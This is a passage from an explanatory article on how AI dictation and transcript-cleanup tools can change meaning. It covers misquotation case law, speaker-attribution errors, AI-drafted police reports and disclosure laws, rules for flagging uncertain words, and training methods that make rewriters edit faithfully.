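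The Court rejected Masson's proposed rule because it saw no way to separate cleanup from other changes except by looking at meaning. It noted that a journalist might correct an obvious slip, such as one name said in place of another, and preserve what the speaker intended. The Court also treated the manner of speaking as part of the meaning, so a boast falsely attributed to someone can injure them even if nobody can prove or disprove its content.

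The Court's reason for rejecting the "rational interpretation" rule applies more directly to dictation. Readers know that a writer who paraphrases an ambiguous source has to interpret it, but they take quotation marks to mean that the writer is reporting the source's words. A tool that picks a plausible reading of unclear speech is interpreting, so its output shouldn't appear as a quotation just because the reading is reasonable.

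Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, disagreed with the test. White argued that a writer who puts words in quotation marks asserts that someone said them, so a writer who knows otherwise has published a knowing falsehood. Under the majority's rule, White wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." Writers who aren't sure of the words can leave out the quotation marks. For harmless changes, such as "my parents" for "my Mother", White would have asked separately whether they damaged the person's reputation.

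White's objection is strongest when a recording exists, as it does when someone dictates. The majority worried about interviewers who reconstruct a conversation from notes, but a tool with the audio doesn't need to reconstruct anything. White's two questions are also useful to a developer, because software can reliably check whether the words changed, but deciding whether the change matters takes judgement.

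Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found that some statements were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless.

A dictation developer can borrow the idea of a material change in meaning, but not the rest of the test. Libel law protects reputations, but a dictation error can matter without damaging anyone's reputation, as when an order for 15 chairs becomes an order for 50. The requirement of knowing or reckless falsehood concerns a person's state of mind, so a tool could make serious mistakes every day without meeting it. The Court was also setting a limit on punishment, and deliberately left room for bad journalism. Finally, a jury compares the quotation with the tape after publication, when both sides have explained what they think it means, while a tool has to decide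 in under a second.

### Words given to the wrong speaker

A meeting transcript can have every word right and still misquote everyone in it. Working out who spoke when is called diarisation, and the usual measure of its mistakes is the diarisation error rate:

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speech credited to the wrong person) / total speech

Each quantity is a length of time. A false alarm is a stretch that the system labels as speech when nobody is talking.

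*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested speaker attribution on 16 recorded meetings with three or four speakers each. The baseline system, which combined Google's live speech recogniser with a model that compares voices, had a diarization error rate (DER) of 36.3%. Speech credited to the wrong person accounted for 22.1 percentage points of that. The test excluded overlapping speech, which is usually even harder to attribute.

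Some attribution errors occur because the recogniser groups several people's words together. In one meeting, someone said "I can explain it", a second person said "Yeah", and a third asked about some code. The baseline system attributed the whole exchange to the person who had said only "Yeah".

He and colleagues built a system that lets participants fix such errors during the meeting:

1. Everyone records a few seconds of speech at the start, so the system has a sample of each voice.
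2. The system transcribes the meeting, splits segments that seem to contain more than one voice, and labels each piece.
3. After every ten segments, a language model shows a short summary of who said what.
4. A participant who spots a mistake says something like "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa."
5. A language model finds the words in question and moves them to Rosa. The system also keeps that stretch of audio as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

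The table shows the effect on speech credited to the wrong person.

| Version | Wrong speaker (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.05 |
| With splitting | 17.33 |
| Splitting, and moving the corrected words | 17.67 |
| Splitting, and learning from the new voice samples | 12.55 |
| All of these | 10.43 |

The big improvement came from using each correction to recognise that person's voice later in the meeting. Moving the corrected words alone did not help. A dictation app could learn from corrections in a similar way, so that changing "Lauren" to "Laurent" once also helps with the next message.

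These results probably overstate the system's performance, because the corrections came from simulated participants. A language model compared each summary with the true transcript and wrote the correction, whereas a real participant must rely on memory while following the meeting. In a check on other meetings, about 79% of the simulated corrections were right. The researchers also tried a simpler prototype themselves in three sessions totaling 51 minutes. The prototype detected nine of their 13 corrections, and a typical correction took 18.5 seconds. That is a long interruption to fix one label, though it may be worthwhile when the label identifies who agreed to pay.

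Corrections can also leave errors behind. In the exchange about the code, the system reassigned "I can explain it" to the right speaker but then attributed the "yeah" to the person who had asked the question, which can mislead readers as much as inventing a "yeah" would.

Another approach uses a language model to check doubtful speaker labels. The system in *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) first compares a doubtful segment's voice with similar segments in the same recording. If the voice is still unclear, a language model chooses the likeliest speaker from the surrounding conversation. As with words that sound alike, relying on context causes errors mostly when someone says something unexpected. If the finance director supports a pay rise, the model may attribute the remark to the union representative.

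People make these mistakes too. In Hansard (1967), an MP complained that the report had dropped a sentence of a speech and attributed the rest to another member. The editor had found the error that morning, and the Speaker promised a printed correction the next day. A meeting app can correct its own copy just as quickly, but not the copies that people have already pasted into emails.

### Police reports written from body camera audio

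All three attribution problems can occur in one police report. Axon's Draft One uses a language model to turn body camera audio into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. The finished report is the officer's account, but its wording may come from the software. It also retells what suspects and witnesses said, and the software has to match each statement to its speaker.

The wording of a police report matters because the report can affect the charges, the plea deal and the sentence, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Lawyers can also use it at trial to challenge an officer's testimony.

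In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the draft report described the officer turning into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) retells the incident and reasonably points out that nobody would sign such a report. A more dangerous error would be to write that a suspect reached "into" a waistband when the officer saw them reach "toward" it.

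Supervisors may not be able to tell which reports to check more carefully. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, describes a study in which Adams and colleagues gave 80 police reports to 92 senior officers, who had approved reports for an average of 22 years. Twenty of the reports were written with help from Draft One. The reviewers identified these no better than chance, but rated them lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile.

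The accuracy result is suggestive but not strong. The reviewers rated how accurate a report seemed and didn't count its errors. Accuracy was also one of five qualities they rated, with a p-value of 0.038. If AI made no difference to any of the five, and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one result that extreme would be 1 − (1 − 0.038)⁵, or about 18%. The reviewers' failure to spot the AI-assisted reports is a stronger reason to require a label.

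California now requires one. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, applies to any official police report that AI wrote fully or partly. It has four main requirements:

- The report must name each AI program and state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part".
- The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
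- The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it used, if any.

Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement. This protects officers from having the software's mistakes treated as their testimony, as long as they correct those mistakes before signing.

SB 524 also covers AI that turns an officer's dictated report into an enhanced narrative, so it applies to some dictation cleanup. But it defines the first draft as the first text that AI produces by itself. Comparing that draft with the signed report shows what the officer changed, not what the AI changed in the officer's spoken words. Suppose the officer dictates "he might have had a knife" and the AI writes "he had a knife". If the officer misses the change, the error appears in both documents. Only the recording or a verbatim transcript would reveal it, and SB 524 doesn't expressly require the agency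 to keep either.

After the law passed, EFF, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One kept no log of which words came from the officer and which from the software. California police departments would therefore need Axon to change the product or have to save the drafts themselves.

Utah's law is weaker than California's. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a policy on AI use, a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports and certification by officers that they checked the report, but EFF lists keeping the first draft only among California's requirements. A bill to amend the Utah law passed the state Senate 28–0 in February 2026, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records no House vote in favour. Wyoming had no rule on disclosure or keeping drafts in 2026, according to SmarterArticles, although police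 there were testing the software. New York lawmakers were still considering rules at the end of November (Wooten, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### When a cleaned-up text can be quoted

Readers use a quotation to judge the speaker for themselves, including how sure the speaker sounded and how carefully they chose their words. Readers can't judge this from cleaned-up text, because they don't know which words the software supplied. Such text shouldn't appear in quotation marks as the speaker's words.

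Almost every printed quotation is already a cleaned-up text. James Goodale wrote in his New York Law Journal column on the Masson case that most journalists change quotations a great deal of the time, without malice. Hansard corrects grammar and still serves as the authoritative record. Readers don't expect to see every "um", so they aren't deceived when one is missing. A speaker who reads a dictated message and then sends it has adopted its wording, much as a minister adopts a speech that an aide wrote.

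This reply is right about messages that the speaker has approved. The customer in the refund example can fairly write that the manager's email "offers a refund", because the manager sent it. Writing that the manager *said* so would be a claim about the dictation, which the customer never heard. The appeal to Hansard is less convincing, because Hansard's readers can look up what its reporters may change, whereas someone reading a quotation from an AI transcript usually can't find out whether the software fixed a verb or removed a "maybe".

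Cleanup is most likely to cause problems for journalists and minute-takers. A reporter who records an interview with cleanup switched on, then copies a sentence into an article, may break their agency's rule without knowing it. They should use a verbatim mode and check the recording, or paraphrase. An app could help by labelling polished transcripts as edited and keeping that label when someone copies the text.

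The reply also fails when a speaker reports someone else's words, because that person hasn't approved the edits. If someone dictates "she said she might come", a tool can delete an "um" before the sentence, but it should keep "might".

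## When to choose silently, mark a doubt or ask

A tool that can't tell what a speaker meant still has to decide what to put on the screen. Take the earlier example "Invite Sam, oh wait, Priya", where Priya could be replacing Sam or coming as well. The tool has six main options:

| Option | What the speaker sees |
|---|---|
| Choose silently | Invite Priya. |
| Keep the spoken wording | Invite Sam, oh wait, Priya. |
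| Highlight | Invite Priya. (with "Priya" underlined) |
| Offer alternatives | Invite Priya. (with a menu that also lists "Sam and Priya") |
| Ask | "Is Sam still invited?" |
| Show a record of changes | Invite Priya. (with a separate view where "Sam, oh wait," is crossed out) |

Choosing silently is fastest, and usually best when the evidence is strong. When the evidence is weak, the tool can at least choose the reading that is easier to spot if it's wrong, which here means keeping both names.

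Keeping the spoken wording adds no new error, but it leaves the recipient to work out who is invited. It also works only when the tool can reliably recognise the words. If a word could be "fifteen" or "fifty", the tool has to write one or leave a gap. *Pisets* recommends leaving out phrases that are too hard to hear, because a wrong transcript can cause errors in software that summarises it and may harm someone's reputation.

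A highlight does little harm if the speaker ignores it, but it doesn't show the other reading. Someone who sees "Priya" highlighted may check the spelling and send the message without considering whether it should say "Sam". A menu of alternatives solves that problem if it includes the right reading. A question is the hardest to miss, but it delays a message that users expect within 700 milliseconds.

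A record of changes doesn't interrupt the speaker. It lists every edit, so it can also reveal mistakes that highlights and questions miss because they appear only where the tool was uncertain. But it helps only speakers who open it.

### A rule for showing a flag

Whether a flag is worth showing depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the chosen reading is wrong
- C, the harm if the speaker sends the wrong reading
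- d, the chance that the speaker catches the error without a flag
- q, the chance that the speaker catches it with a flag
- f, the cost of showing the flag, mainly the speaker's time and attention.

Without a flag, the error does harm only if the reading is wrong and the speaker misses it, so the expected harm is p × C × (1 − d). With a flag, the expected harm is p × C × (1 − q), and the speaker also pays f. The flag is worth showing when it prevents more harm than it costs:

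p × C × (q − d) > f

Suppose the tool has a 5% chance of being wrong, the speaker would catch 30% of such errors unaided and 90% with a flag, and showing a flag does 1 unit of harm. If sending the wrong reading would do 100 units of harm, as it might with an order for 50 chairs instead of 15, the flag prevents 0.05 × 100 × 0.6 = 3 units on average, so the tool should show it. If the error would do only 5 units of harm, as with a slightly wrong word in a chat, the flag prevents 0.15 units and the tool should choose silently. With these numbers, the break-even point is an error that would do about 33 units of harm.

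The same calculation can decide between a highlight and a question. Suppose speakers always catch the error when the tool asks, but a question costs 5 units. For the chair order, the tool should then

- choose silently if the chance of error is below about 1.7%
- highlight the number if it is between 1.7% and 40%
- ask if it is above 40%.

A tool that picks the likelier of two readings has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so it would ask about the chairs only when the two readings were almost equally likely. For a wrong dose with a harm of 1,000, it would ask whenever its chance of being wrong was above 4%.

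This way of reasoning comes from Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Horvitz calculated the expected value of each action by weighing its value if the person wanted help against its value if they didn't:

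expected value = p(wanted) × value if wanted + p(not wanted) × value if not wanted

As the probability rises, the best action changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting. These changes happen at thresholds like the 1.7% and 40% above. LookOut let users set these thresholds, and a dictation tool could do the same.

Horvitz adds that how disruptive an interruption is depends on what the person is doing, so f should be higher while someone is in the middle of a sentence than when they have stopped to read. He also notes that a program that isn't sure can do less. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. A dictation tool does something similar when it keeps "he" in a sentence instead of choosing which of two men it refers to.

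### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each flag separately, but people learn from earlier flags. In the chair example, the tool has a 5% chance of being wrong, so 19 out of 20 such flags would mark text that was right. A speaker who keeps checking correct numbers will probably stop checking. If that lowers q from 0.9 to 0.45, the flag prevents only 0.75 units of harm and is no longer worth showing. The downside of a flag therefore includes its effect on later ones. A developer could allow for this by limiting the number of flags and using them where p × C is highest.

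If a tool underlines a word to flag a doubt, the speaker may also assume that the other words are correct and read them less carefully.

The rule also needs numbers that a tool may not have. The tool can estimate p from the recogniser's probabilities, but these are often too high. It usually can't determine C, because "fifty" might be part of an order for chairs or part of a joke. A developer can use rough categories instead, treating errors in names, amounts, dates, doses and negations as more serious than errors in other words.

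Finally, an error may harm someone other than the person who sees the flag. The speaker can check in a second whether Sam is invited, but if the tool gets this wrong without flagging it, Sam may miss the meeting. If C includes only the harm to the speaker, the tool will flag too few doubts.

### Studies of highlighted words

The most direct measurements of d and q come from a dictation experiment by Vertanen and Kristensson, *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008). They asked 16 people to read short news paragraphs aloud and then click on every error in the transcript. For half of the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger red for greater doubt, and left a gap where it detected a possible missing word. The recogniser's word error rate was 8.5%.

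| Errors | Caught without underlining | Caught with underlining switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the software underlined | 81% | 92% |
| Errors it didn't visibly underline | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

In the first row, "without underlining" means the share of equally doubtful errors that people caught with the feature off. Underlining helped people find the errors it marked, but they seem to have trusted it, because they found fewer of the errors it didn't mark. Neither that drop nor the small overall gain was statistically significant. People took about as long to check the text either way.

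These results give d = 0.81 and q = 0.92, a much smaller gap than in the chair example. With the other numbers unchanged, a flag would prevent only 0.55 units of harm and wouldn't be worth showing. But the experiment probably overstates how many errors people catch unaided, because the participants had just read the correct text and were looking for mistakes, unlike someone sending a chat message.

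Recognisers have changed a great deal since 2008, but their confidence scores are still unreliable. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* tested nine recent recognisers on 90 English recordings. Flagging words that scored below a cut-off caught 36% to 64% of the errors, depending on the recogniser, and only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. The researchers chose the best cut-off for each transcript after seeing where the errors were, which a real tool can't do. They also had to exclude 7,489 missing words, because a word that isn't in the transcript has no score.

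Highlighting doubtful words made no real difference in the same researchers' correction experiment, mentioned earlier. The 36 participants each worked with three levels of highlighting. They reduced the word error rate by 47% with no highlighting, 48% with about 4% of words highlighted, and 45% with 13% to 21% highlighted. Of the 16 people who commented on the feature, ten found it irritating and seven said they came to ignore it.

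The two studies' results are consistent. In the first, underlining raised detection of marked errors by 11 percentage points and lowered detection of unmarked errors by 11. If both effects are real, highlighting helps only when it marks more than half of the errors. Highlighting based on the newer recognisers' scores would mark about half, so we expect little overall benefit. These findings also count against an argument in *Pisets* that highlighting lets people correct a transcript quickly without reading all of it, because someone who reads only the highlighted words will miss every error with a high confidence score.

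Confidence scores also don't show what the rewriter changed, because they only estimate whether the recogniser transcribed each word correctly. If the recogniser transcribes "maybe" with high confidence and the rewriter deletes it, the finished text has no low-confidence word to underline. The tool has to compare the finished text with the transcript to catch such changes.

Highlighting also doesn't help someone who can't look at a screen. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* tested changing how a synthetic voice read back doubtful transcripts. The changes applied to the whole transcript, so they could suggest that something was wrong but not which word. The researchers propose changing the sound of individual words and adjusting the confidence threshold based on how each user responds to earlier results.

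### Asking the speaker to repeat

A question can settle a doubt that a highlight only points out, but the tool has to select the right question. If a word was hard to hear, the obvious request is to repeat it. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes PARDON, a system that tries to predict when a repeat would help.

PARDON learns when to ask for a repeat from pairs of recordings of the same speech, one from a distant microphone and one from a microphone close to the speaker. The same recogniser transcribes both. If the distant recording produces "fifty chairs" and the close one produces "fifteen chairs", clearer audio would probably fix the error, so PARDON learns to ask. If both produce "raise the old theatre" when the speaker meant "raze", a repeat probably wouldn't help, so it learns not to ask. Most error detectors learn from a correct transcript instead, so they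 learn to find every kind of mistake, including those a repeat wouldn't fix.

The system then works in five steps:

1. After each token, a small neural network estimates how many errors a clear repeat would fix there. It uses the recogniser's internal signals, including signs of speech in places where the recogniser wrote nothing.
2. The system groups doubtful words into spans, since one question about a phrase is less annoying than three about single words.
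3. It asks what the speaker said between the words on either side of the span.
4. The recogniser transcribes the answer.
5. A language model uses the answer to rewrite the span. The system leaves every other word as it was, so the model can't damage the rest of the transcript.

The estimate in the first step is

m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

Here e is the chance of an error that a repeat would fix, d is the chance that such an error is one or more missing words (not the d in the flagging rule), and ℓ is the number of missing words. If e is 0.6, d is 0.5 and ℓ is 3, a repeat would fix 0.6 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.2 errors on average.

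The grouping step weighs these estimates against a penalty for each word repeated and another for each interruption. Suppose three neighbouring words score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and the penalty per word is 0.4. The net gains are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.7. If the penalty for an interruption is 0.5, the system asks about all three words, including the middle one, which was probably right. This is the same kind of calculation as the flagging rule, except that it counts every wrong word equally, whether it is a missed "not" or a missed "the".

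#### How well it worked

Parashar and colleagues tested the detector on four collections of meetings and dinner parties. They set it so that 70% of the tokens it marked were wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong tokens it found at that setting, and the last column gives the best result from five other detectors.

| Recordings | PARDON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 32.5 | 25.3 |
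| NOTSOFAR-1 (meetings) | 39.4 | 25.9 |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| DiPCo (dinner parties) | 10.0 | 11.0 |

PARDON found only half of the errors at this setting, even on its best collection. On DiPCo it found 10%, and a simple measure of the recogniser's uncertainty did slightly better. DiPCo had only 0.7 hours of training speech, which explains much of the poor result. When trained on CHiME-6 instead, PARDON found 24.4% of DiPCo's errors.

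Asking for repeats reduced the word error rate by up to 24% in relative terms. On AMI, where the recogniser got 30% of words wrong, the reduction was 23% when a synthetic voice gave the repeats and 16% when they came from the close microphone. A language model that corrected the transcript without asking anyone reduced the error rate by 6%.

Those gains required many questions. The researchers measured the burden on the speaker as the number of interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for each repeated word. The burden was about 6 for the AMI results, which could mean five interruptions and 20 repeated words every minute. Few people would put up with that while dictating. Someone speaking into a phone should need far fewer repeats, because the microphone is close, but there would also be fewer errors to fix.

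No real speakers answered questions in these tests. A person might paraphrase, correct only one word or ignore the request. The current system deletes the doubtful words if it gets an empty answer, so ignoring the request could lose them. A dictation tool should leave the words in place and keep the flag.

A question can also introduce an error. In one example, the recogniser had correctly written "menu", but the system asked about it, the simulated speaker answered "Menu," and the language model then deleted the word. Parashar and colleagues say a finished product should mark the passages it has corrected, because the model can also insert words nobody said. They warn that the system might interrupt people more often if the recogniser handles their accents badly, but they haven't measured this.

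### Questions that repeating can't answer

When a tool can't tell whether a speaker meant "raise" or "raze", it should ask them to choose between the meanings, such as "Do you mean lift the theatre or demolish it?", because the words sound the same however clearly the speaker repeats them. Asking the speaker to repeat "Invite Sam, oh wait, Priya" may not help either, since every word is already clear and they may say exactly the same thing.

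Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, built a system that chooses its question based on the cause of the error. If noise obscured a word, the system asks the speaker to repeat the word or move somewhere quieter. If the sound was clear but the recogniser failed on an unfamiliar word, such as a rare name or technical term, it asks for the spelling or meaning. When both problems seem to apply, it treats the word as unfamiliar, because repeating an unfamiliar word wouldn't help.

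The system found 58% of the wrong words in clean recordings of financial calls, compared with 24% for a standard confidence measure at the same false-alarm rate. Up to three rounds of questions cut the word error rate from 17.6% to 12.1% on noisy financial calls and from 6.1% to 4.7% on Indian-accented English. But on clear recordings of people reading aloud, asking did no better than having a language model correct the transcript without asking.

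The test setup partly explains the gains on accented speech. A language model played the user, and a synthetic voice read its answers clearly in a standard accent. When Peng and colleagues gave the synthetic voice the original speaker's accent, the error rate fell only to 5.2%. A recogniser that makes errors on someone's accented speech will often make errors on their answers too. Another language model judged about 60% of a sample of the questions to be both natural and effective, so a real speaker would probably find many of them awkward or unhelpful.

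Neither system deals with sentences that are clear but have two meanings. For these, the tool has to work out how the readings differ and ask about that difference:

| Speech | Unhelpful question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Invite Sam, oh wait, Priya | Could you repeat that? | Is Sam still invited? |
| Tell Lauren/Laurent | Who did you say? | Lauren or Laurent, with a T? |
| Raise/raze the old theatre | Did you say "raise"? | Lift it or demolish it? |
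| Fifteen/fifty chairs | How many chairs? | One-five or five-zero? |

On a screen, two buttons, one for each reading, would do the same job, and the speaker could tap one. A tool can offer them only if it still has both readings, and a rewriter that receives a single transcript may not have both.

### Wispr Flow's change notice

Wispr Flow has tried notifying users when it changes their text. According to its help page of 29 April 2026, the message "Cleaned up! See what's changed" appeared briefly after the app made meaningful edits. Clicking the message or using a keyboard shortcut opened a comparison of the two versions.

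The notice had four limits:

- It appeared only at the Medium and High levels of cleanup.
- It appeared only after longer dictations. Wispr didn't say how long.
- It never appeared in AI apps such as ChatGPT.
- It stopped for good after five appearances.

Because of the first limit, users on Light saw no notice even when an edit changed the meaning, as with the "maybe" in the coffee message. Light has since become the default, so if that limit still applies, most users never see a notice. The second limit excluded messages such as "I can't come", where one wrong word can reverse the meaning.

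Excluding AI apps is easier to defend if the dictation tool leaves text in them unformatted, as Wispr Flow now does on desktop. If cleanup does run, a notice could matter more in an AI app than in a chat with a friend, because an AI agent might immediately act on a strange request that a person might question.

The five-appearance limit is the hardest to justify as a safeguard. Someone who dictates 50 messages a day could use up all five notices on the first morning, perhaps on harmless edits. The shortcut still works after that, but the speaker has no reason to press it unless they already suspect a change. In the flagging rule, q then falls to d, the chance that they would have caught the error anyway.

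Wispr may have intended the notice only to teach people that the comparison exists, and showing it five times is probably enough for that. The highlighting studies also suggest that users would soon ignore a notice after every dictation. But after the fifth time, the notice stops for every edit, whether it deletes an "um" or a "not". It would be better to stop announcing only the minor edits and keep announcing the serious ones. Wispr already makes this distinction for other messages. Wispr Flow's *Customize notification preferences by category* (2026) explains that users can mute suggestions and milestones, but billing alerts and error messages always appear.

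The comparison could also put the serious edits first. TalkLess, the speech-editing tool described earlier, can show a plain list of cuts and insertions or colour each edit by type, so removed information stands out from removed fillers. All 12 people in a trial by Benharrak and colleagues preferred TalkLess to a simpler editor. That editor also used a different method to shorten the speech, so the trial doesn't show how much the colours helped.

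Since August 2026, Wispr Flow has also let desktop users play back the original audio of any dictation from the previous 14 days. Wispr presents this as a way to find out whether a muffled microphone caused a bad transcript. Speakers can also use it to check whether they said "fifty", which comparing two texts can't show if the recogniser misheard the number.

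## Training a model to edit faithfully

Flags and change notices help speakers catch unfaithful edits, but training determines how often the rewriter makes them. The rewriter learns from pairs of spoken and written text, and picks up whatever editing patterns they contain. If the written versions usually leave out "I think", the rewriter will learn to leave it out too.

### The AgenticASR training data

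Jiang and colleagues trained AgenticASR's rewriter on pairs that a language model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, generated in five stages, instead of collecting real dictation. The examples here are invented.

| Stage | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seed terms | Lists names, terms and number patterns for a setting, such as meetings | Laurent, invoice, $25 |
| 2. Spoken version | Writes an utterance around three to five seeds, with fillers and perhaps a self-correction | um tell laurent the invoice is thirty no twenty five dollars |
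| 3. Clean version | Writes the text a reader should see | Tell Laurent the invoice is $25. |
| 4. Simulated recognition errors | Cuts 20% of the pairs short and adds mistakes to the spoken side | um tell lauren the invoice |
| 5. Quality check | Rejects clean versions that lose, add or change meaning | Rejects "Tell Laurent the invoice is $30." |

After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 100,000 pairs. They used 85% to train a small language model, MiniCPM-5-1B, and kept the rest to check its progress.

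The fourth stage prepares the rewriter for imperfect transcripts, but it could also train the rewriter to guess. In the example, the input contains "lauren" and the correct output is "Laurent", though nothing in the text shows that the name is wrong. A model that learns from many such pairs may start replacing names that were right.

The trained rewriter also drops some words that carry meaning. In one test recording, a customer says "I have like five hundred dollars in there", and the rewriter produces "I have $500 in there." Before a number, "like" can mean "about". The reference text also has "$500", so this counts as correct. In another recording, the rewriter keeps "maybe" in "maybe twelve percent".

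### One correct answer for every example

Training adjusts the model to make each target text more probable. The usual measure of error, or loss, is

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + …]

where x is the spoken text and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the target.

Training on pairs of dictated and edited text works well when only one edit is right. But suppose a speaker says "Invite Sam, oh wait, Priya", and in 100 similar training pairs, the second name replaces the first 70 times and is added to it 30 times. The model minimizes its loss by giving the two readings probabilities of 70% and 30%. These probabilities reflect the doubt, but a tool that shows only the most likely text will write "Invite Priya", just as it would if the model were certain.

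Every pair in the AgenticASR data has one clean text as its target, so the rewriter never learns to flag a doubt or ask a question. A developer could create examples that teach this by starting with two meanings, writing a spoken sentence that fits both, and marking the ambiguity in the target text.

Some apparent inconsistency arises simply because the model has no indication of which style of text to produce. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained a recogniser on recordings that each had a verbatim and a cleaned transcript, using tags to specify which one to write. When only 10% of the training transcripts were verbatim, the tagged model scored about 80% for transcribing disfluencies, while an untagged one scored 2%. They used separate tags for disfluencies and for sounds such as coughs. A similar tag for hedges could let users control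 them separately, which a single cleanup slider doesn't allow. But tags only specify a style, so they can't resolve an ambiguity such as whether Sam is invited.

### What pass-through cases teach

Jiang and colleagues made 8% of their pairs pass-through cases, in which the input and the target are the same clean sentence. These cases, like the examples with no self-correction, show the rewriter that there isn't always something to fix.

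These pass-through cases contain no fillers, corrections or simulated errors, so they mainly teach the rewriter to leave polished sentences alone. Sentences that only look untidy, such as "Tuesday, no, Wednesday morning, yes" or "He be working," are harder to leave alone. A developer who wants the rewriter to preserve these should include them as pass-through cases too.

Jiang and colleagues compared AgenticASR with FormalASR, the single speech model that Ning and colleagues trained to write formal text straight from audio. They also tested general-purpose language models that cleaned up the same recognisers' transcripts. These are the scores on pass-through cases, out of 100:

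| Recogniser | AgenticASR | FormalASR | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 90.68 | 83.73 | 87.93 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 91.47 | 88.06 | 88.85 |
| Whisper Large | 80.84 | not tested | 83.60 |
| Whisper Base | 48.69 | not tested | 56.80 |

FormalASR's two versions are retrained copies of the two Qwen recognisers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training a speech model directly to correct text may bias it towards rewriting sentences that are already clean. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and at least two other explanations are possible.

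The first possible explanation is the choice of training examples. Ning and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrite Chinese transcripts, which gave them 969,000 training pairs after filtering. They removed pairs whose texts differed too little or too much, because they wanted "a meaningful degree of formalization", so FormalASR probably saw few pass-through cases. The second is language. FormalASR's additional training was entirely in Chinese, but 44% of the recordings in the full test set are in English. Retraining FormalASR with 8% pass-through cases and testing it only in Chinese would help distinguish between these explanations.

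FormalASR's training data is also missing some hedges. In one of the three example pairs that Ning and colleagues print, the formal version drops 我想 ("I think").

The Whisper results show that pass-through scores don't measure restraint alone. A weak recogniser introduces errors into a clean sentence before it reaches the rewriter, so leaving the text alone is no longer the best response. The general-purpose model did better with these transcripts, perhaps because it was better at reconstructing them.

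### Penalising leftover disfluencies

A rewriter can also change too little. Kumar and colleagues found that their model sometimes repeated disfluent words even when the input labelled them as disfluent. They added what they call a contrastive penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × average of [−log(1 − s)]

At each position in the output, s is the probability that the model gives to words on a list of disfluencies, with less weight on the later pieces of a split word. The setting λ, set to 0.3, controls how much the penalty counts. For "Send it Tuesday, no, Wednesday", the list would contain "Tuesday" and "no". If the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.5 after "Send it", the penalty at that position is 0.69. If the probability is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05.

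On transcripts of real Hindi interviews, the penalty raised one model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, from 84.2 to 91.1 out of 100. But it only discourages the model from keeping words it should remove, such as "um", and adds no extra protection against dropping words it should keep, such as "not".

The formula could also penalise a correct answer. In "Send it Tuesday, no, Wednesday, no, Tuesday", the speaker abandons "Tuesday" and then returns to it. If the word is on the list, the penalty discourages the model from writing the right day.

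### Limiting what the rewriter can change

Other methods restrict the rewriter, and each restriction blocks some useful edits along with the harmful ones.

| Restriction | Failure it helps prevent | Useful edits it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Give the rewriter the audio | Replacing a clearly spoken word with a likelier one | Corrections based on general knowledge |
| Choose among the recogniser's hypotheses | Writing something the recogniser never proposed | Restoring a word that every hypothesis lacks |
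| Protect words with high confidence scores | Changing words the recogniser got right | Fixing confident mistakes |
| Edit only marked spans | Unrelated changes elsewhere in the message | Rewording a whole sentence |

Audio sharply reduced Gemini's break-rate in the experiments by Kudryavtsev and colleagues, but its effect on repairs depended on which model wrote the draft. When Gemini corrected a separate recogniser's medical transcripts, having the audio raised the share of words it repaired from 2.06% to 3.31%. In one case, Gemini corrected the recogniser's "see you soon" to "seizure" only when it had the audio. When Gemini corrected its own drafts, it made fewer repairs with the audio than without. It had already used the audio to write those drafts, so receiving it again may have added little. As with the break-rates, the different instructions may explain part of this result. Voxtral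 repaired more words with the audio even in its own drafts.

Choosing among hypotheses is safer but leaves more errors in place. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, picking one of five West Frisian hypotheses lowered the word error rate from 13.5% to 12.1%, while having GPT-5.1 write its own version lowered it to 8.9%. Always picking the best of the five would have lowered it only to 9.6%. In one example, the speaker said that there were *only* about twenty people at an information evening. All five hypotheses were missing the word for "only", and GPT-5.1 restored it.

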